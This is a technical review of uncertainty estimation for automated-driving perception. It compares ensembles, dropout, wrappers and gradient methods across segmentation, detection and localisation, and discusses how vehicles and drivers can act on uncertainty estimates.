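In segmentation, an ensemble's predictions can be combined without matching or grouping because every network labels the same pixels. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on BDD100K, which adds night, rain, snow and American streets. Their ensemble had five members that differed in architecture or in the alterations made to their training images.

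| Test data and network | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, single network | 95.5% | 74.1% | 1.5% |
| BDD100K, same network | 83.9% | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| BDD100K, trained with random colour changes | 89.4% | 49.1% | 5.1% |
| BDD100K, average of the ensemble's members | 89.8% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K, ensemble | 91.7% | 56.2% | 1.1% |

The first network's pixel accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points. If it was overconfident at every score level, its average confidence fell by only about 3.5 points, and the rest of the accuracy drop appears as calibration error.

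Random colour changes during training improved both accuracy and calibration. Combining the five ensemble members added 1.9 points of pixel accuracy and removed about three quarters of the remaining calibration error, so it mainly improved calibration. The mean IoU was still far below its Cityscapes value, which means the rarer classes suffered most. The calibration error of 1.1% is computed over all pixels, so it barely reflects those classes and could hide severe overconfidence about pedestrians.

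Cygert and colleagues found a similar result under a larger shift, training on images from the computer game GTA and testing on Cityscapes. A plain network labelled 60.1% of pixels correctly, with a calibration error of 23.4%. Training the same design with colour changes raised accuracy to 83.7% and reduced the calibration error to 6.5%, about as good as a more elaborate method that repainted the training images in the style of artworks. The ensemble reduced the calibration error further, to 1.1%. On new images from the game, however, its calibration error was 1.0%, compared with an average of 0.2% for its members. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps when networks are overconfident but can worsen calibration when they are already nearly calibrated.

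BDD100K mixes weather with differences in cameras, cities and time of day, so these figures cannot show how much of the loss comes from rain or darkness. ACDC is better for measuring this because it has matching images taken in good conditions. It also has masks for regions where people could not be certain of the class from the bad-weather image alone. A network that labels such a region correctly with 99% confidence may be right by chance, but a calibration error based only on the ground-truth labels would still reward its high confidence.

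Differences in ensemble design and metric probably explain much of the disagreement between Cygert and colleagues and Hofstätter. Cygert and colleagues combined complete networks with different architectures and training images and measured calibration, whereas Hofstätter used heads that shared one set of features and measured ranking. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* were also separate networks, but the software had to decide which of their boxes belonged to the same object, and it often got this wrong in crowded streets.

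## Whether results on traffic signs hold for other perception tasks

Most of the detailed work on guaranteed error probabilities uses cropped pictures of traffic signs, but a car must also detect people, locate them and segment the road. The formulas behind the guarantees can apply to any task in which each output is clearly right or wrong. Error rates and rankings of methods come from experiments, so researchers have to test them again for each task.

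### The case for transfer

Sign classifiers and object detectors often contain the same networks. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, two of the models in the TS-1M sign tests, can also extract features for a detector. If a car's sign classifier and pedestrian detector use images from the same camera, one measurement of rain or lens dirt can serve both.

Wrappers and conformal prediction treat the model as a black box, so their calculations don't depend on the task. Two errors in 200 independent cases give a wrapper the same upper limit on the error rate for pedestrians as for signs. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute and the engineering company IAV applied a wrapper to an existing AI component. It gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a wrapper can be added to other models, but not that its estimates are good.

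Quality factors chosen for traffic signs may not carry over easily to other perception tasks. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, the most useful factors depended on the type of blood cell. For one type, a combination of density and homogeneity measures worked best. A wrapper for road scenes might likewise need different factors for cyclists and vans.

### What the sign experiments leave out

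The sign benchmark supplies images already cropped to the sign. In a car, a detection network has to find the sign first. If the detector finds 90 of 100 signs and the classifier misreads 2% of those, the car reads about 88 correctly. A wrapper around the classifier can estimate the 2% error rate, but it gets no input for the ten missed signs. The published error limits therefore cover only classification errors, even for signs.

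Signs are also rigid and standardised, so two "20" signs in Germany differ mainly in size, angle, lighting and condition. Pedestrians vary in height and clothing, and they change shape as they walk. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a generative model to add variety to the pedestrians in a detector's training images. In one example, a detector misses a pedestrian and a car even with the score threshold as low as 0.1.

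People can also hide one another, and a detector may discard one of them even after finding both. Its software treats boxes that overlap too much as duplicates and deletes the extras. In their pedestrian experiment, Gerber and colleagues set the overlap limit at 0.4. Two people who are each 40 pixels wide, with centers 15 pixels apart, have boxes with an overlap of 25/55, or 0.45, so the software would delete the lower-scoring box. A classifier that receives one cropped sign cannot make this error.

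Combining frames is also harder. A majority vote works for a sign because its class stays the same throughout the approach, but a pedestrian's position changes. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 42 centimetres between the first and last of ten frames at 30 frames a second, so averaging the ten positions would place them 21 centimetres behind their current position. A tracker avoids this lag by predicting the movement and matching new boxes to people it already follows. *UncertaintyTrack* (2024) added the detector's estimates of position uncertainty to several trackers and found that this improved tracking in complex scenes.

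### An uncertainty wrapper for pedestrians

The closest test of whether the traffic-sign results transfer is the pedestrian wrapper in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. All its images come from the driving simulator CARLA, in which a car drove automatically through a town while the software recorded pedestrians crossing in front of it at distances of up to 25 metres. The detector, YOLOv3, was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs.

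The quality factors included the pedestrian's distance, type and position in the image, and how much of the pedestrian was hidden. Others described the weather, such as the sun's position, rain, fog and road wetness. Gerber and colleagues trained the wrapper on about 1.2 million data points with evenly varied weather. For calibration and evaluation, they drew the weather from ten years of observations. They also kept each recorded sequence within either the calibration set or the evaluation set, so that nearly identical frames could not appear in both.

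A detection counted as a failure if the intersection over union of the detector's box and the pedestrian's true box was below 0.25. This standard is lenient, since a box of the right size could lie 24 pixels to the side of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and still count as correct. The usual minimum of 0.5 would allow only 13 pixels. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the wrapper can predict missed pedestrians rather than imprecise boxes.

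The table compares the plain decision tree with the ordinary wrapper for single sign images by Groß and colleagues.

| Component | Signs | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0727 | 0.2028 |
| Resolution | 0.0075 | 0.0818 |
| Unreliability | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| Overconfidence | 0.000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Brier score | 0.0661 | 0.1218 |

The variance implies that the detector failed for 28% of the pedestrians, assuming that it was right more often than wrong, while the sign classifier's error rate was 7.9%. The higher Brier score for pedestrians therefore doesn't mean that the wrapper worked less well. The wrapper's resolution was 40% of the variance for pedestrians and 10% for signs, so the quality factors separated risky cases from safe ones much better for pedestrians. Distance and occlusion probably account for much of this difference. Overconfidence was negligible in both experiments.

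However, each data point starts with a simulated pedestrian whose position is already known. In a car, the wrapper can't use the distance or degree of occlusion of a pedestrian the detector missed, because neither has been measured. The wrapper estimates the probability that the detector would miss a pedestrian under given conditions. The car also needs the probability that someone is there when the detector has found nobody, which depends partly on how common pedestrians are.

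Suppose the detector misses 39% of pedestrians at a certain distance. If someone stands at a particular spot in 2% of frames, and the detector reports nobody there, the probability that a person is present is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.39}{0.02\times0.39+0.98}\approx 0.008$$

This assumes no false alarms. Outside a school, where someone might be standing in 20% of frames, the same detector would leave a probability of about 9% that someone is there. The wrapper's estimate is the same in both places, so a car would have to combine it with information about how often pedestrians appear at each one.

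The calibration and evaluation images also came from the same simulator, so the test did not measure the effect of a shift to real streets. The 28% error rate may not apply there either, because YOLOv3 was trained on photographs and may detect simulated people more or less reliably than real ones.

### Classifying and locating the same objects

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested whether the same methods work best for classification and localisation. They cut single objects out of BDD100K images and scaled each cutout to 256 by 256 pixels. The seven classes were cars, trucks, buses, bikes, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. They trained one set of networks to classify the object and another to output the four coordinates of its bounding box. They compared ensembles of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout using 20 passes.

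They then tested the networks on KITTI, which contains images from around Karlsruhe, and on 2,000 cutouts from the Canadian CADC dataset, recorded mostly in real snowfall. They also used software to add rain and fog to BDD100K test images, and collected 438 pictures of unusual examples of familiar objects, such as seated people and concrete mixers. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three architectures. "Class error" and "box error" are expected calibration errors.

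| Test images | Accuracy, single network | Class error, ensemble | Class error, dropout | Box error, ensemble | Box error, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 94.8% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.299 | 0.171 |
| KITTI | 96.5% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.344 | 0.182 |
| CADC | 92.8% | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.331 | 0.187 |
| Light rain, simulated | 85.0% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.280 | 0.228 |
| Heavy rain, simulated | 72.9% | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.281 | 0.296 |
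| Light fog, simulated | 91.2% | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.197 |
| Heavy fog, simulated | 83.0% | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.242 |
| Unusual people and vehicles | 89.5% | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.271 | 0.206 |

The best method depended on the task. For classification, the ensemble had a lower calibration error than dropout on six of the seven shifted sets and a lower Brier score on all seven. For localisation, dropout was better calibrated on every set except heavy rain, though the ensemble placed its boxes more accurately on every set.

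The class and box errors measure different things, so 0.011 and 0.299 aren't directly comparable. The box error compares stated coverage with observed coverage at ten levels. Both methods derive the stated coverage from how much their outputs vary, and a scaling factor fitted on labelled images might bring it closer to the observed coverage.

The best place for dropout also depended on the task. Dropout in a single layer directly after feature extraction worked well for classification, except on the unusual objects, but gave poor uncertainty estimates for box positions under every kind of shift. Dropout in the final layers worked better for positions. A developer who tuned dropout on a sign classifier and copied the setting to a detector could therefore get poor uncertainty estimates for object positions.

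Heavy simulated rain reduced classification accuracy by 22 percentage points and heavy fog by 12. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the average overlap between predicted and true boxes fell from 0.858 to 0.769 in heavy rain and to 0.784 in heavy fog. Diet and colleagues conclude that fog harms localisation more than rain because it blurs the outlines of objects, but these overlap figures don't clearly support that.

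Real bad weather harmed classification less than simulated bad weather did. Accuracy on CADC was 92.8%, compared with 95.1% for the same two classes on familiar images. The training data already contained 1,950 images with snow and 1,896 with rain, so the conditions in CADC were not entirely new. Simulated rain harmed classification more than simulated fog, even though only 36 training images showed fog. The simulated rain may look quite different from the real rain in the training images.

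The cutouts also leave out some of the hardest parts of detection. Each contains one main object, so the networks always had an object to classify and could not miss one. Diet and colleagues also removed objects less than 30 pixels wide. Even with these simplifications, the ranking from classification did not hold for localisation.

### Why some methods are hard to use in detectors

A sign classifier gives one output per image, so any measure of the network's internal state refers to that output. A detector calculates features for the whole frame and derives all its boxes from them. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that a method using these shared features or the network's parameters can at first estimate uncertainty only for all the boxes together. In the scene by the school, an unusual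 bus might raise the estimate for the whole frame, but that would not show whether the cyclist's box is wrong.

Class scores, dropout and ensembles are easier to transfer because they provide separate values for each box. Riedlinger and colleagues adapted a method that doesn't, which uses gradients. During training, the gradient of the loss indicates how the parameters should change to reduce an error. On the road the correct answer is unknown, so the method treats the network's own box as correct and calculates how much the parameters would have to change to fit it:

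$$g_j = \nabla_w L\bigl(\mathrm{cand}(\hat y_j),\, \bar y_j\bigr)$$

Here *w* is the network's parameters, *L* is the training loss and $\bar y_j$ is box *j* used as a label. The candidates, $\mathrm{cand}(\hat y_j)$, are the raw boxes with the same class as box *j*, a sufficient score and enough overlap with it, so they probably belong to the same object. Without this restriction, the loss would penalise the network for every other object it found, since the label contains only box *j*. A large gradient suggests that the box may be wrong.

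A small additional model, trained on labelled images, turns the sizes of these gradients into a probability that the box is correct. Riedlinger and colleagues trained such models for the other methods too, with YOLOv3 as the object detector. The table shows how well each estimate separated correct from incorrect boxes (AUROC) and how much of the variation in box overlap it explained (R²). Pascal VOC contains general photographs.

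| Estimate | AUROC, VOC | AUROC, KITTI | R², VOC | R², KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 0.907 | 0.965 | 0.483 | 0.789 |
| All class scores | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.539 | 0.789 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.616 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.615 | 0.842 |
| Gradients | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.625 | 0.854 |

On VOC, the ensemble was best at separating correct from incorrect boxes, while gradients were slightly better at predicting overlap. The differences are small, but the ranking of the methods again depended on whether the estimate concerned the object or its position. Combining gradients with dropout, the ensemble and another method raised the AUROC to 0.980 on VOC and 0.987 on KITTI, so the estimates contain partly different information.

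These results are more favourable to ensembles and dropout than Hofstätter's, in which the detector's plain score did best. The additional model may explain part of the difference, since Hofstätter used fixed formulas instead. On VOC, applying this model to the class scores achieved half of the ensemble's improvement in AUROC without running more networks. Hofstätter also tested under shift, whereas Riedlinger and colleagues used familiar images.

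A gradient version that used only the last layer processed about 35 frames a second on a graphics processor, compared with 43 for the score alone, 31 for dropout, and 9 for an ensemble whose members ran one after another.

For pedestrians, the estimates other than the score were useful mainly when avoiding misses mattered more than avoiding false alarms. The KITTI evaluation images contained 1,152 pedestrians. With about 100 misses, the combined estimate produced roughly 250 fewer false alarms than the score. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021), the score missed more than 50 pedestrians at about 1,100 false alarms, while several of the new estimates missed almost none. But the score gave the lowest total of misses and false alarms, around 350.

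The near-zero number of misses should be interpreted with caution, because the additional model cannot recover a pedestrian who has no bounding box. The 2021 version also warns that the method needs extensive testing, including under domain shift, before use in a safety-critical system.

### Whether a ranking of methods can transfer

Evidence from outside driving suggests that whether a ranking of uncertainty methods carries over to a new setting depends on what changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared methods for models that locate buttons and other items on screenshots. The ranking stayed mostly the same when only the dataset changed, but it could reverse when the interface to the model changed, and with it the information available to the methods. The paper recommends choosing the method again in the second case. By analogy, a ranking might hold when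 moving from German to Polish signs but not from a sign classifier to a detector, whose outputs have a different form.

A ranking can also disappear under strong shift. Box coordinates are measurements, so tests on other measurements are relevant to localisation. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with shifts such as a new type of turbofan fault and the use of air-quality sensors in winter. On familiar data, conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset.

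Under the strongest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. The benchmark showed no systematic difference in their ranking, although seven datasets may be too few to reveal moderate differences. Improvements on validation data from the original conditions were almost unrelated to improvements under strong shift (rank correlation 0.04). For some new conditions, choosing a method by its results on clear days could therefore be little better than choosing at random.

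The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, kept its coverage close to the target on the points for which it returned a result, except on one dataset, where coverage was only 67%. However, it returned none for 85% of points on average. A car could not rely on such a method alone if it provided no usable position for most pedestrians in fog.

### Sign findings compared with other tasks

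The table compares the main findings on traffic signs with the evidence for the other tasks. "Untested" means that no direct measurement was found. Both findings confirmed for detection rely on a single simulated experiment by researchers at the institute that developed the wrapper.

| Finding from signs | Detection | Localisation | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in successive frames depend strongly on one another | Untested | Untested: *UncertaintyTrack* measured tracking performance instead | Untested |
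| Quality factors help to separate risky cases from safe ones | Confirmed in simulation, with pedestrians' positions known | Untested | Untested for wrappers, though windscreen measurements improved calibration |
| A wrapper's estimates show almost no overconfidence on new images from the same source | Confirmed in simulation | Untested | Untested |
| Ensembles gave the best trade-off in tests that included signs | Contradicted by Hofstätter under shift, but Riedlinger and colleagues found a benefit on familiar images | Contradicted for calibration by Diet and colleagues on eight of nine test sets | Confirmed for calibration in unfamiliar streets by Cygert and colleagues |
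| The error rate for single images was about 8% | Contradicted: 28% for simulated pedestrians | Untested: the rate depends on the required precision | Contradicted: 4.5% of pixels in familiar streets and 16.1% in unfamiliar ones |

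## Passing uncertainty to the vehicle and to the driver

An estimated probability of error makes driving safer only if the vehicle or the driver acts differently because of it. The vehicle's planner, the software that chooses the path and speed, can use a new estimate for every frame. A driver can take in far less information and may need several seconds to respond.

### What the vehicle can do with an estimate

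Suppose the car approaching the school reads a speed limit sign, with a high estimated probability that the reading is wrong. The simplest response is to reject the reading and keep to the previous speed limit. Rejecting an uncertain pedestrian detection is riskier, because the car could hit a real person.

The car could also fall back on a simpler function. Henne and colleagues proposed an architecture in which a separate component merges the network's outputs with those of a verified but less capable safety path. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) object that this proposal doesn't specify which uncertainty information the component receives or how it processes that information.

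Slowing down shortens the braking distance and gives the camera more frames, although more frames of a muddy sign may repeat the same error. Giving more weight to another sensor helps only if that sensor measures the same thing. Radar can measure the distance to a van in fog, but it can't read the number on a speed limit sign. The perception component can also pass the planner a full probability distribution instead of a single answer, so the planner can account for every possible speed limit.

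### Four patterns for handling uncertainty

Groß and colleagues derive four patterns from two design choices. The first is whether the perception component provides one value with its uncertainty or a distribution over possible values. The second is whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation.

| Information provided | Fixed limit | Limit depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
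| One value and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| Full distribution | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

An uncertainty supervisor replaces a value with a safe default if the value's uncertainty exceeds the limit. A safety margin selector instead searches the distribution for a value cautious enough to meet the limit.

They tested the patterns in a simulation of platooning, in which one vehicle follows another closely to save road space. If both vehicles drive at speed *v*, the minimum safe distance is

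$$d = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v^2}{2b_L}$$

Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, *a* is its highest acceleration during that time, $b_F$ is the braking it can reliably achieve, and $b_L$ is the hardest braking the leader can achieve. The last term is the leader's braking distance. If the tyres' grip limits the leader's braking, $b_L$ equals *g*μ, where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between the leader's tyres and the road.

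A model estimates the friction coefficient μ. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the follower would then expect the leader to need a longer distance to stop than it does and would drive too close. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1.

Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.64 on a wet road, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.04. The reported value may be lower than the true friction with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. If the component adds a fixed margin of 0.15 and reports 0.79, that probability is about 9 in 100,000, which exceeds the limit, so the supervisor discards the value and uses 1.1. The safety margin selector instead uses 0.81, the lowest value that meets the limit. At 70 km/h, the follower can drive 6.3 metres closer with 0.81 than with 1.1.

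The table gives the average safe distance in the simulation.

| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

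The best pattern reduced the distance by about 29% with the short reaction time and 13% with the long one. The reduction was 4.3 metres in both cases, because the longer reaction time adds the same distance to every row. Most of the gain came from using the distribution, although Groß and colleagues emphasise the value of adapting the limit to the situation. With a fixed limit, replacing the supervisor with the margin selector reduced the distance by 2.0 metres, and adapting the selector's limit reduced it by only another 0.3 metres.

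The simulation assumes that the model's distribution of errors is correct, so it shows the possible benefit of good estimates without testing whether a real model can provide them. The limits were 1 in 100,000 when a driver supervised the vehicle and 1 in a million otherwise. In the sign experiment with ten-frame series, the wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72%, or 720 times the looser limit, so a supervisor with either limit would overrule every sign reading. Imprecise friction estimates have the same problem. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cautious value would exceed 1.1, so the follower would gain nothing over the worst-case assumption.

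*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) interprets the patterns as forms of "value overriding", in which safe values replace uncertain ones. This works only if a safe value exists. For the leader's friction, it is the highest possible value, and for a speed limit, it may be the lower of two plausible readings. When a pedestrian is missed, the supervisor has no value to replace, so the car has to limit its speed according to the probability that an undetected pedestrian is present.

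When several inputs are uncertain, a developer can give each one a fixed share of the acceptable uncertainty. But if one input is less uncertain than its share allows, the unused part can't go to another input that exceeds its share. Combining the uncertainties first and checking only the resulting safe distance avoids this, but the developer must then know how the errors depend on one another. Groß and colleagues leave open how to handle this dependence between components and between successive moments.

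### When to slow down for an uncertain sign

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h reads a speed limit sign as "80". The reading has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case the true limit is 50. The penalties below are assumptions, with the penalty for needlessly staying at 50 set to 1.

| Action | True limit is 80 | True limit is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Stay at 50 | 1 | 0 |

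Driving at 80 has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and staying at 50 costs 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the car should stay at 50. In general, if *u* is the probability of error, the slower speed is better when

$$u\,C_{\text{fast}} > (1-u)\,C_{\text{slow}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u > \frac{C_{\text{slow}}}{C_{\text{fast}}+C_{\text{slow}}}$$

With these values the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. If wrongly driving at 80 were only 30 times as bad as needlessly staying at 50, the threshold would be 3.2%, and at an error probability of 2% the car should speed up. At that probability, the decision changes when the ratio is 49. The rule has the same form as the one Taylor and colleagues use to decide whether to keep a detector's box.

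The result also depends on the true speed limit in the 2% of cases where the reading is wrong. Suppose the true limit is 50 in only a quarter of these cases and 100 in the rest. The probability that driving at 80 is too fast is then 0.5%. The expected loss from driving at 80 falls to 0.5, compared with 0.995 for staying at 50, so the car should speed up.

A wrapper's estimate is also an upper limit on the network's error rate. If the limit is 2% but the actual error rate in that situation is 0.5%, the car stays at 50 even though speeding up would be the better choice on average. A distribution shift can cause the opposite mistake. The wrapper's limit of 0.72% is below the threshold of 0.99%, so the car would accept an "80" in that group even if the sign is a "50" altered with tape that the network misreads in every frame.

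The car's third option is to stay at 50 km/h until it has more frames. At 30 frames a second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which the car travels 4.6 metres. Waiting that long has almost no downside and can correct intermittent errors.

### Weighing sign confusions by severity

A real sign classifier can confuse signs in many ways, each with its own cost. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) calculate the risk of accepting each class and choose the class with the lowest risk. They express the cost of each confusion in euros, based on estimated fines and damage. Needless caution can also be expensive. For instance, misreading a 30 mph limit as a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading it as a 15 mph limit.

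They first collect the network's softmax scores over a short part of the approach and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them. From this they calculate how often each class would have the highest score. They then use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst cases. If ε is the share of cases that count as worst, and the possible costs $c_1 > c_2 > \dots$ have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

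$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{v}c_jp_j + c_{v+1}\left(\varepsilon-\sum_{j=1}^{v}p_j\right)\right]$$

where the *v* most expensive outcomes fit entirely within the worst share ε, and the next one fills the remainder.

Suppose the fitted distribution assigns probabilities of 0.96 to "80", 0.03 to "50" and 0.01 to a stop sign. The costs, in thousands of euros, are again assumptions.

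| Class accepted | True sign "80" | True sign "50" | True stop sign | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "80" | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| "50" | 1 | 0 | 25 | 1.21 | 3.4 |

For "80", the CVaR is (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.03) / 0.1 = 7.0. Accepting "80" gives the lower average cost, but "50" has the lower CVaR because CVaR ignores most of the cases in which nothing goes wrong. A developer who uses CVaR therefore accepts higher average costs in exchange for less severe failures, to a degree that depends on ε.

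Liu and colleagues tested the method on images of ten types of sign from the German benchmark, which they degraded with pixel noise and lower resolution. They had trained the network on the original images, so the test involved a simple, simulated distribution shift. Choosing the class with the lowest risk led to the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than choosing the class with the highest score. Some types of sign require the same action, so confusing them does not change what the car should do. In poor images the method often chose the construction sign, for which the car slows down and drives cautiously.

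Another version, used over the car's whole approach, averages the risks over time, giving recent images more weight. The car can act once the lowest risk falls below a chosen threshold, which was €10,000 in the experiments. A higher threshold lets the car decide earlier, while a lower one may leave it little time to act.

The calculation is weak because it takes its probabilities from the fitted distribution, which describes how much the network's outputs vary. This need not match how often they are wrong. For the taped "50", the calculated risk of accepting "80" could therefore be close to zero. Probabilities from a wrapper or a calibrated network could replace the fitted ones, but each confusion would need its own probability.

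### Giving a damaged part of the image less weight

Uncertainty can also influence perception before the network produces an output. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine one front camera with a laser scanner. Mud often covers only part of a lens, so their system gives less weight to the damaged part of the image and keeps using the rest.

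During training, software adds faults such as lens dirt, darkness and motion blur, and records the damage to each pixel as a number *M* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict an uncertainty *V* for each pixel. Its training target is

$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\, e^{\alpha M}$$

With α = 3, as in most of the network's output layers, a completely destroyed pixel should have about 20 times the uncertainty of the same pixel in a clean image. The system then multiplies each region's features by exp(−η*V*), where *V* is the region's uncertainty and η is a positive number learned in training. If η were 0.1, an uncertainty of 1 would give a weight of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 20 would give a weight of 0.14. A second set of weights controls how much the system relies on the camera as a whole relative to the laser scanner.

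Tao and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. TransFuser, the strongest of the four comparison systems, also combines camera and laser data, but its weights do not depend on a measure of sensor damage.

| Degraded sensors | TransFuser | Variance-guided fusion |
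|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| Laser scanner | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. If the runs are independent, the differences are between 1.7 and 2.6 times their standard errors. This is evidence of a benefit, especially when both sensors are degraded, but its size is uncertain with only three runs.

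Average uncertainty over the image rose to 29 times its value on clean images for severe motion blur and 12 times for dirt on the lens, but only 1.1 times for a colour shift. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network's features are fairly insensitive to colour shifts, but they haven't established whether such shifts affect the driving.

The weighting of the two sensors has a similar problem. When both sensors deteriorated together, the laser scanner's weight fell sharply, but the camera's weight increased. The scanner's uncertainty covers a wider range than the camera's, so the same level of damage can make the camera look more reliable than it is. Tao and colleagues propose further calibration to make the two uncertainty scales comparable.

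The test used new routes and some more severe damage, but the same software generated the faults for both training and testing. Real dirt and scratches may differ in texture and in how long they last. The method also can't find a reliable region when the camera provides no signal, so Tao and colleagues recommend a separate sensor check or a fallback function for that case.

### Experiments that showed drivers the system's uncertainty

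A car that relies on a driver to supervise or take over may also need to signal when its perception is becoming unreliable. Researchers have tested such signals in driving simulators.

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 59 Swedish drivers used an automated car in simulated snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself, and the other did not. On average, the drivers with the display took control faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the automation less.

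Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a symbol to show drivers when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks during the drive. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes) than those without it. They also reported more trust in the automation, and the symbol seemed to improve their awareness of the situation.

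The two experiments had conflicting results on trust, but in both, drivers responded better when the automation failed. Drivers should trust the automation when it works and doubt it when it is likely to fail, so neither a higher nor a lower trust rating is good in itself. A single rating after the drive can't show whether they made that distinction, but their behaviour in a failure gives some evidence of it.

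In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while participants did a visual search task. The display helped participants adjust their trust and led to safer takeovers. Eye tracking suggested that they also changed where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. However, the display increased their workload and made the search task harder, since they had to look at both.

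In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation becomes uncertain and when it fails, so they can make the display a good guide to failure. On the road, a network may still report low uncertainty in fog or when it misreads a damaged sign. The display would then show low uncertainty while the automation was failing, and drivers who had learned to look away at such times could be worse off than drivers without the display. A display based on poorly calibrated estimates therefore may not provide the benefits found in these experiments.

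### Continuous displays or a few clear alarms

A continuous display of uncertainty can give the driver time to prepare. If fog thickens over several minutes, the driver can watch the uncertainty rise and take over before the system reaches its limit. An alarm gives no information until the uncertainty crosses a threshold, and by then the driver may have only seconds to understand the problem.

The argument for alarms is that drivers don't have to keep checking them. Unlike a bar on the dashboard, a sound or vibration can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Drivers may also stop noticing a display that almost always shows the same level.

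Alarms lose their effect if too many are false. Suppose a camera deteriorates enough to need the driver's attention once every 500 hours of driving. The detector catches every such case but gives a false alarm once every 20 hours. In 500 hours the driver gets 25 false alarms and one real one, so fewer than 4% of the alarms are real. After dozens of alarms with no visible cause, the driver may respond slowly or ignore them, an effect psychologists call habituation. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then warn later or miss some real cases. Any degradation detector, including the one behind Tesla's visibility alert, involves this compromise.

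Neither kind of display should show the network's latest estimate directly. As the pedestrian example with the decision tree showed, an estimate can double when a person moves a few centimetres across a boundary. A display that followed every change would flicker, and an alarm would switch on and off. To prevent this, a developer can average the estimates over a few seconds or use two thresholds, for example turning a warning on at 2% and off only when the estimate falls below 1%. Both methods delay the information slightly.

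Different uncertainties also matter for different lengths of time. The car may have passed a sign before the driver understands that the system's reading of it had a 2% chance of error, so the planner is better placed to respond. Dirt on the lens or thickening fog lasts long enough for the driver to act. A combined design could show these conditions in a few simple levels and keep sound or vibration for cases that need immediate action. The three experiments didn't test this division.

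### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) sets the approval rules for driver control assistance systems, which help to steer the car and control its speed. The driver must supervise these systems and remains responsible. The original version took effect on 22 September 2024.

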